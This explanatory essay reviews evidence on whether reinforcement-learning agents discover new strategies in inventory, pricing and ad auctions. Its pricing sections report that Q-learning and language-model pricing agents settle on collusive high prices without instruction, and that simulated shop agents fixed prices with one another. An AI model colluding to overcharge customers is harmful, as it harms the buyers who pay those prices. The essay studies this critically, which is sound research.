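The proof relies on extreme conditions, which imply that the firm sells at most one unit every 132 periods on average and that a lost sale costs at least 7,920 times as much as storing a unit for one period. Even then, the guaranteed saving per period is little more than a millionth of the cost of storing one unit. The theorem is useful for showing that the advantage is real and where it comes from, but it is almost no help in estimating how much a shop would save.

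This rule probably counts as a new strategy within the mathematical model, because it beat strong known rules at minimizing the firm's cost, which is the firm's goal in the model. It is still a modest addition to an old formula, and a field experiment would be needed to test whether the advantage holds with real suppliers and customers.

### Lack of data, or nothing left to find?

AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier programs without using human games, while DeepStock improved when its designers pushed it toward human theory. The base-stock rule has been proved optimal for the simple ordering problem, whereas Go openings were habits that nobody had proved to be best. An agent has nothing to gain by departing from the base-stock rule when the proof's assumptions hold, but this doesn't mean that ordering has no discoveries left.

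Lack of data is part of the explanation. Xie and colleagues ran artificial tests in which the base-stock rule was provably optimal, so learning methods could at best match a known strategy. In one test, with only 20 demand histories for training and validation, three methods without imposed structure failed to match it, with costs 5%, 9% and 45% above the minimum. In another, they gave the replay method the base-stock structure and about 130 days of demand per product. Its excess cost fell from 8.3% with five training products to 1.8% with twenty.

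But Alibaba had 50,000 training histories, and the replay method did well on those data without help from theory. So I think most of DDPG's large deficit came from the difficulty of training that algorithm.

The known rules could also be improved, at least for lost-sales problems with long delays, where Chen and colleagues' search found rules that beat them in simulation. The remaining gains may be small once a firm uses a capped base-stock rule. Alibaba's problem has lost sales and delays of typically five or seven days, so better rules could exist there.

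DeepStock may have learned a strategy that departs from the textbook base-stock rule. Its target can depend on the delivery schedule, so the imposed structure does not force it to treat all incoming stock alike. Alibaba could check by giving the policy pairs of situations with the same forecast and total stock but different delivery dates. If the target differs within a pair, the policy has departed from the rule, and researchers could then test whether doing so saves money.

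## What have learning agents found in pricing?

Companies have used reinforcement learning to set real prices for handbags, everyday goods and hotel rooms. They report gains, but nothing in the published results looks like a new pricing strategy. The best candidate for a discovery comes from simulations in which pricing agents learn to charge more than the competitive price without being told to. A 2026 audit of more than a thousand trained pairs of agents makes it hard to believe that they learned to punish rivals for cutting prices, as many researchers had concluded.

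### Learned prices on Tmall

*Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes Alibaba's tests of deep RL, which combines RL with neural networks, on the prices of Tmall products, beginning in July 2018. The researchers had no simulator to train an agent in, and an agent that began with random prices would have lost real money, so they first trained it on records of prices chosen by specialists and the sales that followed. They scored it on revenue or profit per visitor because the number of visitors to a product page varies so much that it hides the effect of the price.

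One trial tested a learning agent in a 15-day sale of luxury goods, mainly handbags and clothes, with about ten of each item in stock. The agent chose among nine discount levels for each of 500 items, while managers priced 2,000 similar items by hand. The two groups of items had performed alike in the 15 days before the sale. During the sale, the agent's items brought in roughly 40% more revenue per visitor. They also made a profit on average, while the managers' items made a loss.

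The managers lost money because they raised revenue by cutting prices below cost, which the agent mostly avoided. It went below cost on day 26, and revenue and profit per visitor then rose for the rest of the sale, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the cut. RL is supposed to be good at giving up profit today to earn more later, but this happened once, and nobody knows how sales would have gone without the cut. Selling goods at a loss to attract customers is also an old retail practice.

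Another trial compared 1,000 everyday products priced by the agent with 3,000 similar ones priced by managers. Over 30 days, revenue per visitor increased from the previous year by about five times as much for the agent's products as for the managers'. For example, the agent's products might have earned 5 cents more per visitor than a year before, and the managers' 1 cent more. The actual amounts were not published.

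The managers were also easy to beat. They usually set a price at the start of the month and changed it only if revenue disappointed them. The agent could revise every price daily, and a simple rule that also revised prices daily might have captured much of the gain. Liu and colleagues generally kept prices within each product's historical range, so the agent had little chance to find a better price outside that range.

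### Comparing products instead of customers

The cleanest trial would show different prices to randomly chosen customers at the same time. Liu and colleagues say this is illegal, so they compared products matched by brand, category and sales pattern. To check the method, they priced two matched groups the same way for 30 days, and the groups' results differed by only 1%.

That check does not rule out competition between similar products. If the agent makes one handbag cheaper, some shoppers will buy it instead of a similar handbag in the managers' group. The trial then records a gain for the agent and a loss for the managers, although Alibaba has only moved a sale from one product to another.

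*Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) describes a trial in which an algorithm set the prices of 40 products drawn at random from 390 slow sellers on Tmall. The algorithm learns from groups of products with similar demand. Revenue per customer increased more for these 40 products than for the rest on 26 of 30 days. Because the selection was random, nobody picked products that were likely to improve, but the 40 could still have taken customers from the other 350.

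### Five hotels in Shanghai

In 2015, a budget hotel chain called China Lodging Group was testing reinforcement learning on room prices. According to Rawat, the agent chose only the average discount on a hotel's remaining rooms, which could be 10%, 20% or 30%. A conventional optimizer then decided how many rooms to offer through each of five sales channels.

The problem was small enough for the agent to learn from real bookings. The agent divided the 90 days before each night's stay into ten periods and grouped revenue per room sold so far into eleven levels. With three discounts to choose from, it had 330 values to estimate. It explored on about one decision in ten, when it chose a discount at most one step away from the one it rated best.

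The chain drew five hotels at random from ten candidates and ran the system from March to June 2015. It could not charge guests different prices at the same time either, so researchers compared each hotel with a weighted average of other Shanghai hotels, chosen from a pool of 271. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% (p = 0.009). Room rates rose by 5.9% and occupancy by 5.2%, though neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

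The gain is large and fairly credible because the hotels were chosen at random, though five hotels over four months is a small sample. The hotels gained in different ways, one mostly through higher rates and another more by filling more rooms. Choosing well among three ordinary discounts can evidently be worth a lot of money, but it could hardly produce a strategy that hotel managers had never considered.

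### Two sellers and fifteen prices

The simulated markets give agents more freedom. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied two sellers of similar products that each cost 1 to supply. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁, and seller 2's works the same way. Three pairs of prices show the conflict between the sellers.

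| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The two sellers earn the most together when both charge about 1.93, the price a monopolist owning both products would charge. But either can then earn more by cutting its price to 1.66, which gives the other a reason to cut too. If the sellers meet only once, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, which researchers use as the competitive price.

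The simulated sellers meet over and over. In each round, both choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, knowing only what each charged in the previous round. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices, or situations. A seller keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation, with 3,375 entries in all. This method is called Q-learning. After each round, the seller updates the entry for the price it just charged:

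Q ← 0.85 × Q + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best Q in the new situation)

At first the sellers choose prices at random. The share of random choices then shrinks toward zero, and each seller increasingly charges the price with the highest value in its table. The sellers cannot communicate, and nobody programs them to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with an index:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

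The index equals 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. It averaged 0.85 in the main experiment and stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across different rates of learning and exploration. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

In one typical setting, the sellers needed about 850,000 rounds of learning to settle. At one round every five minutes, that would take roughly eight years, so a firm would have to do most of this training in a simulator.

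### The price-cut test

High prices alone do not show that learning agents found a strategy, because agents that learned poorly might overcharge by mistake. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by making price cuts unprofitable, for example by responding to a cut with a price war.

Calvano and colleagues looked for this by waiting until a pair of sellers had settled and then forcing one to cut its price for a single round. The other, still following its learned table, cut its price in the next round. Both prices then returned to their old level, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases.

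Calvano and colleagues also tried forcing very small price cuts. In the next round, both sellers dropped their prices below the level of the forced cut. They argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

Another result suggested that the threat of punishment kept prices high. Agents that put little weight on the future should not care about later punishment, and when Calvano and colleagues lowered the weight on next round's profit from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. But they note that this weight also affects how quickly the agents learn, so a change in learning speed could explain some or all of the drop. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites later simulations in which agents reached high prices without remembering past prices, and so without any way to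 respond to a price cut.

### Is it really punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, then switched off learning and examined the finished tables. Their index uses prices instead of profits:

(average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The pairs averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. The price-cut test also worked as before, and a one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

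They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices later returned to normal. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response in the same market. The response is strange for a rule that deters price cuts, because a seller gains customers when its rival raises its price. But it does not refute the punishment interpretation, because a strategy could in principle call for a price war after any unexpected move.

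The return to high prices is also weak evidence. Two fixed tables always produce the same next pair of prices from the same previous pair, so prices must eventually settle at one point or in a repeating cycle. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of tables, all 225 possible starting price pairs led to the same point or cycle, so prices would return to it after any disturbance. Even when the tables were filled with random numbers, prices returned to their earlier values 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained tables.

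This may also explain the response to small cuts. Calvano and colleagues found that the learned tables, averaged over many sessions, give fairly competitive prices in most situations. Any departure from a pair's usual prices, up or down, large or small, therefore tends to put the sellers in a situation where their tables give lower prices, even if no part of either table is a threat.

The more important test is whether price cuts are profitable. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies that are neither punishment schemes nor equilibria can produce the whole pattern of cut, response and return. Ruling this out requires checking every possible deviation, which den Boer and colleagues did for a market with two prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did it for 15 prices by holding one seller's table fixed and calculating the other's most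 profitable response exactly.

A one-round price cut gains a seller 0.035 on average and then costs it 0.208 in later profit. But the best possible plan raises a seller's long-run profit by 17.5% on average. Such a plan can keep using the rival's predictable responses over many rounds, for instance by steering the rival into situations where its table gives a high price and undercutting it there. Only one of the 1,024 pairs had both sellers already responding to each other as profitably as possible.

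This seems to contradict the 2020 results, in which about half the sessions in the main experiment ended in equilibrium and sellers missed only 0.2% of potential profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only a single change of price, after which the seller goes back to its learned table. The 2020 paper supports this explanation, since it refers to solving linear equations, and the equations would not be linear if they allowed for the best choice in every later round. Training also explains part of the gap. In five pairs that trained until their tables stopped changing, as in the original study, the best plan gained 10.4%. That is still a large gain, though five pairs are too few to settle the size of the effect.

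### When agents meet strangers

Pricing agents may coordinate only with the partner they trained with. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing agents trained in different sessions. The profit index immediately fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. As the agents kept learning, profits recovered to nearly their old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with learning switched off. Across 2,000 random matchings, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, which corresponds to a fall in price from about 1.78 to 1.53. Each agent's table contained useful responses only to the prices its old partner had tended to charge. Differences in the prices the old pairs had settled on did not explain the fall, because agents did just as badly when those prices were the same.

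They also matched each agent with a scripted seller that starts at a high price and switches permanently to the competitive price once its rival undercuts it. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents undercut it. This confirms that the agents have no general rule for keeping prices high. It is not a fair test of whether they respond sensibly to threats, because they had never trained with such a seller and could not have recognized it.

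A firm would therefore gain little from buying such a trained agent and using it against a rival with a different one. It might gain if both agents kept learning from live prices, but even the faster relearning takes tens of thousands of rounds, and the firm would earn less during that time.

(The brittleness is not universal. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw prices collapse among strangers, but that high prices survived when each agent could remember only its own last price.)

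### A strategy, a habit or a failure to explore?

The way the agents explore may explain this. As random choices become rare, a pair of agents keeps returning to the same few situations, so most entries in each agent's table keep their initial values or reflect only a few early trials. An agent would have to try a longer series of price cuts to learn that it is profitable, but by then it has almost stopped exploring.

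Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that sellers using their version of Q-learning can get stuck at a high price because they never learn that undercutting is profitable. Sellers can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way, so where they end up depends on chance. The proof guarantees only that the probability of ending up at the high price is above zero. It relies on every seller happening to charge the high price throughout the exploration period, which might be very unlikely, so it does not explain why high prices are so common in simulations.

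If poor exploration is the cause, giving the agents more prices to choose from should make the habit harder to maintain, because the same amount of practice has to cover more situations. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit, the profit index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues had earlier measured 0.7 with 100 prices, but their agents trained until their strategies settled, while the audit gave every pair two million rounds. The amount of training therefore probably matters a lot.

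Defenders of the punishment reading have answered some earlier criticism. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguish genuine collusion, in which sellers deter price cuts, from spurious collusion, in which they fail to notice that cuts would be profitable. They argue that agents that explore at random learn the genuine kind. But their evidence includes the one-round price-cut test, and they wrote before the best longer plans were calculated in the audit. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) still build on the punishment reading in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. They found that penalizing agents for responding differently after a rival's deviation lowered prices, as one would expect if punishment kept them high. However, their method also nudges agents directly toward the competitive outcome, and they describe the punishment reading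 as a modeling assumption.

Q-learning can produce real punishment in a simpler market. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, used an agent trained in a market where sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5 and all customers buy from the cheaper seller, paying no more than 4. The agent charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the last round. If its rival undercuts, it charges 1, and it returns to 4 after a round in which both charged 1. Undercutting at 3 earns the rival 180 instead of 120, but in the next round, if both charge 1, the rival earns 30 instead of 120. The rival gains 60 and then loses 90, so undercutting is not worthwhile unless the rival values profit in the next round much less than profit in the current one.

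The strategy this agent found was a rediscovery, like tit-for-tat. Game theorists call it win-stay, lose-shift and have studied it since at least 1993. The agent worked less well with people than with copies of itself. Normann and colleagues ran an experiment with 300 participants, some of whom could hand their pricing to the agent or take its advice. By the last of five games, prices were lower in these groups than among participants who had no agent, partly because people overrode or undercut it.

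In the market that Calvano and colleagues studied, I think the agents learned a pricing pattern specific to each pair, and it lasted because they stopped exploring. This is not a new strategy. Economists have had theories of how sellers keep prices high without an agreement since at least the 1960s, and the agents' version breaks down when an agent is paired with one it didn't train with. The researchers did learn something new, which is that very simple learning programs can end up overcharging without being instructed to. That matters for competition policy whatever the cause, because customers pay the same high price.

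### German gas stations

The best-known evidence from a real market is Assad and colleagues' study of German gas stations. According to Bichler and colleagues, margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations after both adopted pricing software. Margins at stations without local competitors did not change. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that margins also did not rise when only one of the two competing stations adopted the software.

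A margin is the difference between price and cost, so prices rose by much less than 28%. If our shopkeeper, who buys at 6 and sells at 10, raised her margin by 28%, her price would go up by 11%.

The gain appeared only where two competing stations both used the software, so it probably came from weaker competition. If the software had simply been better at judging what customers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. However, stations chose whether to adopt the software, and something else about the places where both stations adopted it might have contributed.

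Nobody has shown that these programs learned to keep prices high, or that they work like the agents in the simulations. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. Normann and colleagues cite a survey in which 27% of companies that sell repricing software said their algorithms were self-learning, a term that could mean many things. Fixed rules can also raise prices. Brown and MacKay, as summarized in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, find that prices rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. If a station's program matches every price cut within minutes, its rival has little reason to cut, and a programmer could easily write that rule by hand.

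### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiments on whether pricing agents built on language models charge too much without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) treats their work as the starting point for research on preventing collusion. Normann and colleagues group it with studies of neural-network agents that also learned collusive strategies nobody had programmed.

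Language models remove one of the main reasons for doubting that simulated collusion could happen in practice, which is that the agents learn too slowly. A Q-learning agent starts with no knowledge and needs hundreds of thousands of rounds, while a language model can set a plausible price in the first round. But, as with the ordering formulas, it is harder to establish that a language model discovered a strategy, because it has probably read about price wars and cartels. Agents running simulated shops have also fixed prices with one another.

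Researchers are now asking whether language-model collusion depends on the partner, as it does in Q-learning. Two copies of one model might coordinate easily because they reason alike, but real competitors may use different models with different instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) studies this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and varies how patient the agents are and what they can see of their rivals' past prices. Its theory predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient, because that agent gives more weight to the immediate profit from undercutting. *Who Leads and Who Collects* studies markets where the sellers use different language models. It would also be useful to run the test that the Q-learning agents failed, in which agents that have learned to keep prices high with one partner meet a partner from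 a separate run.

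## What have learning agents found in advertising auctions?

A learning agent gets far more practice in advertising auctions than in pricing, because one ad campaign can enter thousands of auctions a minute. In live trials, learning agents have improved results by between a fraction of a percent and about a third, but the largest gain was among advertisers that weren't competing with one another. The findings that look most like discoveries come from simulated auctions.

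### How a site sells an ad slot

Most online display ads go through real-time auctions. *Real-Time Bidding by Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Cai, Ren and Zhang, 2017) describes how each visit to a page creates impressions, or chances to show someone an ad, and the site auctions each one immediately. The process usually takes a fraction of a second.

*Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes the ad auction on Taobao, Alibaba's largest shopping site. For each visitor, the system picks a few hundred ads that might suit them, predicts how likely they are to click each one, and ranks the ads by bid times click probability. Suppose ad A bids 2.00 per click and has a 5% chance of a click, while ad B bids 3.00 and has a 3% chance. A wins because its score is 2.00 × 0.05 = 0.10 and B's is 3.00 × 0.03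 = 0.09. If the visitor clicks, A pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place, which is 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.80.

This is a form of second-price auction, in which the next-best bid determines what the winner pays. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so it makes sense to bid less than the slot is worth. Suppose an impression is worth 10 to our shopkeeper, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If she bids b, she wins with probability b/10 and keeps 10 − b:

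average profit = (b / 10) × (10 − b)

Suppose a bidder values an ad slot at 10, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, bidding 10 always wins but earns her nothing. Her best bid is 5, which wins half the time and earns 2.50 on average. In a simple second-price auction she should bid the full 10, because her bid affects only whether she wins, not what she pays.

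A budget changes this advice. Say she enters 100 second-price auctions like this one with 320 to spend. If she bids 10, she pays 5 on average and runs out of money after 64 wins. If she bids 8, she misses the most expensive fifth of the slots and wins about 80 at an average price of 4. The right bid depends on auctions that haven't happened yet, which makes bidding well suited to RL.

Advertisers can't make these decisions by hand, so platforms run automatic bidders for them. Meta's bidder chooses one number per minute, and the auction system multiplies it by the estimated chance that each impression leads to a sale. The bidder's inputs include how much of its budget it has spent and how many of the expected opportunities have passed, but not what slots are worth to rivals, how much money rivals have left or what rules they follow.

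### Meta tunes an existing rule

A simple bidding rule works like a thermostat:

new bid = old bid + K₁ × gap + K₂ × (sum of all gaps so far)

The gap is the share of opportunities that have passed minus the share of the budget spent. If half the opportunities have passed and the campaign has spent only 40% of its budget, the gap is 0.1 and the bid goes up. The two constants determine how strongly the bid responds to the gap. Meta's actual rule is more complicated, with a couple of dozen constants. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used RL to find better values for them in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*.

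The agent first needed data on what different bids would lead to, so for two weeks Meta added random noise to its bids on a small share of traffic, typically moving them about 5% up or down. This lowered performance by about half a percent, close to the most the company would accept. The data covered about 200,000 campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions. Meta used neural networks to help estimate the long-run value of different bids, but discarded them after training and put only the new constants into its old rule. Advertisers want to understand a program that spends their money, and even a slightly worse policy could cost millions of dollars within hours.

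Meta then ran two week-long live tests, each with about 50 billion impressions. The new constants improved the main performance measure by 0.17% in the first (95% interval 0.05% to 0.30%) and 0.16% in the second (0.03% to 0.27%). The effect is probably real, but a smaller company would have struggled to detect it.

Rawat attributes the small gain to the quality of the existing rule, but the design of the trial also kept the gain small. Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could choose only among versions of the existing rule, and that the training method is reliable only near the bids in the data. The agent therefore could not have found a completely different way of bidding, however profitable. The trial measured how much tuning was worth at Meta, but it provides very little evidence about whether better strategies exist.

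The performance lost to the noise was small compared with the gain it produced. If the noise covered 5% of traffic, the total loss over two weeks was equal to 0.35% of one day's performance, which a lasting gain of 0.17% would recover in about two days. Meta might have profited from exploring more widely, but the advertisers in the experiment would have borne the losses.

### Alibaba's gain shrinks under competition

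Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, trained agents to bid for ads among Alibaba's search results. The existing rule set a bid for each keyword. Each agent instead chose one of 100 multipliers every hour, and the bid for each impression was that multiplier times the predicted chance of a purchase.

The hourly schedule dealt with differences between one day's auctions and the next, a problem that Go programs never face. In simulations with ten ads, an agent that learned from individual auctions beat the incumbent by 250% on the day it trained on but did 10% worse than the incumbent on another day, because it had learned chance patterns in the first day's traffic. The hourly agent scored 120% on the training day and kept 99% on the other.

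The live gains were smaller. They measure purchases per unit of advertising cost, compared with the incumbent.

| Live test | Average gain |
| --- | --- |
| Ten ads with no keywords in common | 35% |
| A thousand competing ads | 6% |
| A thousand competing ads, with a shared reward | 13% |

The ten ads had no keywords in common, so their agents were unlikely to bid in the same auctions. Each bid against advertisers still using the old method. To see why this matters, suppose every advertiser spends 50 in the morning, when slots cost 10, and 50 in the evening, when equally good slots cost 5. Each gets 5 + 10 = 15 slots. One advertiser that moves all its money to the evening gets 20 slots, a gain of 33%. But if they all look for the cheapest slots, prices even out at about 6.67 and the average advertiser gets 15 again, because the total number of slots hasn't changed.

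A gain measured against opponents that don't change their strategies is therefore a reasonable forecast for the first firm to adopt a method, but a poor one for a whole market. The gains that last must come from something other than rivals' mistakes, such as showing ads to people who are more likely to buy. This may be the source of the remaining 6%.

The fall from 35% to 6% is only a rough measure of the effect of competition. The two tests used different numbers of ads, results for the ten ads in the smaller test ranged from a 10% loss to a 65% gain, and the larger test lasted one day. Zhao and colleagues suggest competition only as a possible reason for the fall.

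The shared reward gave each agent credit for purchases from all the ads, so an agent had less reason to outbid another ad that would make better use of the slot. Alibaba could arrange this because it ran all the bidding agents. Independent firms have no such incentive to hold back, and agreeing to bid this way might count as collusion.

Jin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they replayed three hours of Taobao's records. They divided the merchants among 1 to 30 agents. Total sales were highest with three or four agents and fell as more were added, because the agents bid high early and ran out of money.

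### Generative bidding

Many recent systems, called generative bidders, borrow a method from language models. They learn to predict the next bid in the record of a campaign, much as a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. The record also includes how well the campaign did afterward, so engineers can specify a high return and get the kind of bids that preceded high returns in the past.

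A bidder trained on a fixed set of records mostly imitates the bidding in them. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) identifies the inability to explore beyond those records as one of the main limits of such methods. Researchers are now adding reinforcement learning so that bidders can do more than imitate, but *TUGB* (2026) warns that exploring in live auctions is financially risky and that bidders need safeguards against unreliable simulations.

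Newer bidders have nevertheless beaten older ones in live tests. The Chinese video company Kuaishou tested the bidder from *PlatformBid* (2026) on its live-streaming ads, and the shopping site AliExpress tested one from *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* (2026). *HOBA* (2026) and *AHBid* (2026) report two more trials.

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *PlatformBid* | 13 days | A heavily tuned generative bidder | 0.68% in conversions, 0.30% in platform revenue |
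| *HOBA* | 7 days | A generative bidder with rules, refined for over three years | 3.3% in return on investment |
| *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* | 21 days | A generative bidder that plans one budget period at a time | 3.42% in sales |
| *AHBid* | 14 days | An earlier automatic bidder, HiBid | 13.57% in return |

The 5.65% rise in sales per unit of ad spending reported for the AliExpress trial is presumably an average across campaigns. Total sales rose by 3.42% and total spending by 1.96%, so the overall ratio rose by only about 1.4%.

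*HOBA* reports gains of 3.0% on 5% of traffic, 3.3% on 20% and 3.5% on all of it, so its advantage did not shrink as more campaigns adopted it. This is encouraging after Alibaba's experience, but it isn't clear what the 3.5% was measured against, since no campaigns were left on the old system. The 3.0% and 3.3% figures may share a weakness of Tmall's pricing trials, since new bidders can look better by taking slots from old ones.

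Kuaishou avoided that problem by giving each bidder its own isolated third of the traffic. Its trial had the smallest gains in the table. The platforms and incumbents differ too much to attribute this to the isolation, but the result is the most reliable evidence of what happens when a new bidder takes over a market.

None of these gains shows that a bidder found a new strategy. The bidder in *PRO-Bid* (2026), for example, beat a highly optimized RL system at keeping campaigns within advertisers' limits. It adjusts a single number at each step, so it can surprise specialists only in how high it bids and when. An unfamiliar pattern of timing could count as a new strategy, but someone would have to extract it and show it to specialists, as researchers did with AlphaZero's chess concepts.

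*AuctionNet* (2024), a public benchmark, offers a simulated market based on a real advertising platform, and records of 10 million ad opportunities, 48 automatic bidders and more than 500 million auction entries. Anyone can use it to test a bidding idea many times without buying real ads, as in a closed game, but live results may be much weaker. Alibaba's simulator predicted a gain of 99% for the ten ads, which gained 35% in live auctions.

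### Q-learning bidders that settle on low bids

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders who each value an item at 1 and can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Both use Q-learning, the same method as the simulated sellers that charge more than the competitive price. The bidders are even simpler than those sellers, because they keep one estimate for each bid and store no record of earlier auctions.

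After a million auctions, bidders in second-price auctions had settled on bidding 0.95, the competitive outcome. In first-price auctions, the average winning bid was only 0.24. The bidders could not threaten each other because they could not react to each other's last move.

Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to how the bidders recover from experiments. Suppose two bidders each value the item at 1. Both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction and split the wins, so each earns 0.35 on average. One tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other starts losing, tries other bids and eventually matches 0.35. Now each earns only 0.325 on average. Both still have a higher payoff estimate for 0.30 from when they split the wins at that bid, so they drift back down. In a second-price auction, lowering a winning bid doesn't save the winner money, so bids aren't drawn down in this way.

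Bidders in second-price auctions still climbed to the competitive level when the researchers started them at low bids, so difficulty finding low bids does not explain why they bid competitively. When the researchers nudged exploration toward lower bids, second-price bidders settled on low bids too, which supports the paper's explanation.

The auctioneer can correct this by revealing the lowest bid that would have won, which lets bidders update their estimates for every bid after each auction. They then see that 0.30 would have lost to 0.35, lower the outdated estimate, and raise their bids close to 0.95. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved auctions on its Ad Manager platform to the first-price format.

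Later simulations suggest that the low bids depend on details of the setup. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the bids depend on the bidders' initial estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set above anything a bid could earn. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) found that the auction format had almost no effect on revenue with simple Q-learning bidders, and that the number of bidders mattered more. With bidders that pace their spending, first-price auctions raised more revenue than second-price ones. Real advertising bidders manage budgets, so this result is probably closer to practice.

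These experiments are closed games, although both bidders can profit at the seller's expense. The low bids are not a new strategy. Economists have studied collusion in auctions since at least the early 1990s, and neither bidder has learned a rule for keeping bids low. Either could earn more immediately by bidding slightly higher. The experiments are useful to auctioneers, who can check how learning bidders respond to an auction format before adopting it.

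### Auctions designed by neural networks

A seller can also use learning to design the auction itself. In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson worked out which auction brings in the most revenue for a single item. With several items the problem is much harder. Suppose one buyer values each of two items at an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Selling the items separately at 0.50 each brings in a total of 0.50 on average. The best design charges about 0.67 for one item or 0.86 for both, and brings in about 0.55. Theorists still had no general solution for two bidders and two items when Dütting, Feng and colleagues tried neural networks in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017).

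One network decides who gets each item and another decides what they pay. Training raises the seller's revenue while pushing down each bidder's regret:

regret = profit from the best possible lie − profit from an honest bid

When regret is zero, bidders have no reason to lie about their values. The method isn't reinforcement learning, because the researchers can calculate directly how a small change to the networks affects revenue and regret. They trained the networks on 640,000 random sets of bidder values and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

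| Setting | Previous best revenue | Network's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One buyer, two items worth 0 to 1 each | 0.550 (proved optimal) | 0.554 |
| One buyer, one item worth 4 to 16 and one worth 4 to 7 | 9.781 (proved optimal) | 9.734 |
| Two bidders, two items worth 0 to 1 each | 0.862 | 0.878 |
| Two similar bidders, items worth more or less as a pair | 2.765 | 2.871 |
| The same, but one bidder tends to value the items more | 4.209 | 4.270 |

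In the first two settings, the networks essentially recovered the known solutions, including which buyers get which items. In the last three, which had no known theoretical solution, the networks' designs beat the best ones from earlier computer searches by 1.4% to 3.8%.

A network can slightly exceed the "optimal" revenue, as in the first row, because its regret is tiny but not zero. This added about 0.7% to revenue in that row, so it could explain part of the gains in the new settings but probably not all of them. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) applied the same method to bidders whose values are related and verified that its auctions gave bidders no reason to lie. The learned auctions earned more than both Myerson's design and a second-price auction in 8 of 12 deliberately difficult cases.

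The new designs are the best candidates for discoveries in advertising or auctions. Specialists did not know them, they beat strong alternatives, and they are scored on revenue, which is what a seller wants. The method also rediscovered known answers, which makes its new ones more credible, as with AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences.

But the networks made these discoveries in a closed game. Dütting and colleagues assume that the seller knows how likely each bidder is to have each value, so they can generate as many realistic bidders as they need. A real seller has to estimate these probabilities from past bids, and bidders who realize that may bid low now to get better terms later. They may also distrust an auction whose rules are hidden in a neural network, and advertise elsewhere. A seller would need a field experiment to find out whether an extra 2% of revenue in the model remains after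 bidders react in these ways.

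## Why does the business record show small gains and few new strategies?

Rawat concludes from a survey of documented deployments that reinforcement learning in live use typically improves on a company's existing methods by one or two percent. The agent usually controls one narrow part of a larger system. A 1% gain can be worth a great deal to a very large company, but it is not comparable to the new corner sequences AlphaGo Zero found in Go. Forecasts depend on why the gains are small. If agents mainly lack realistic practice, better simulators could lead to discoveries, but if companies' methods are already close to the best possible, there is little left to discover.

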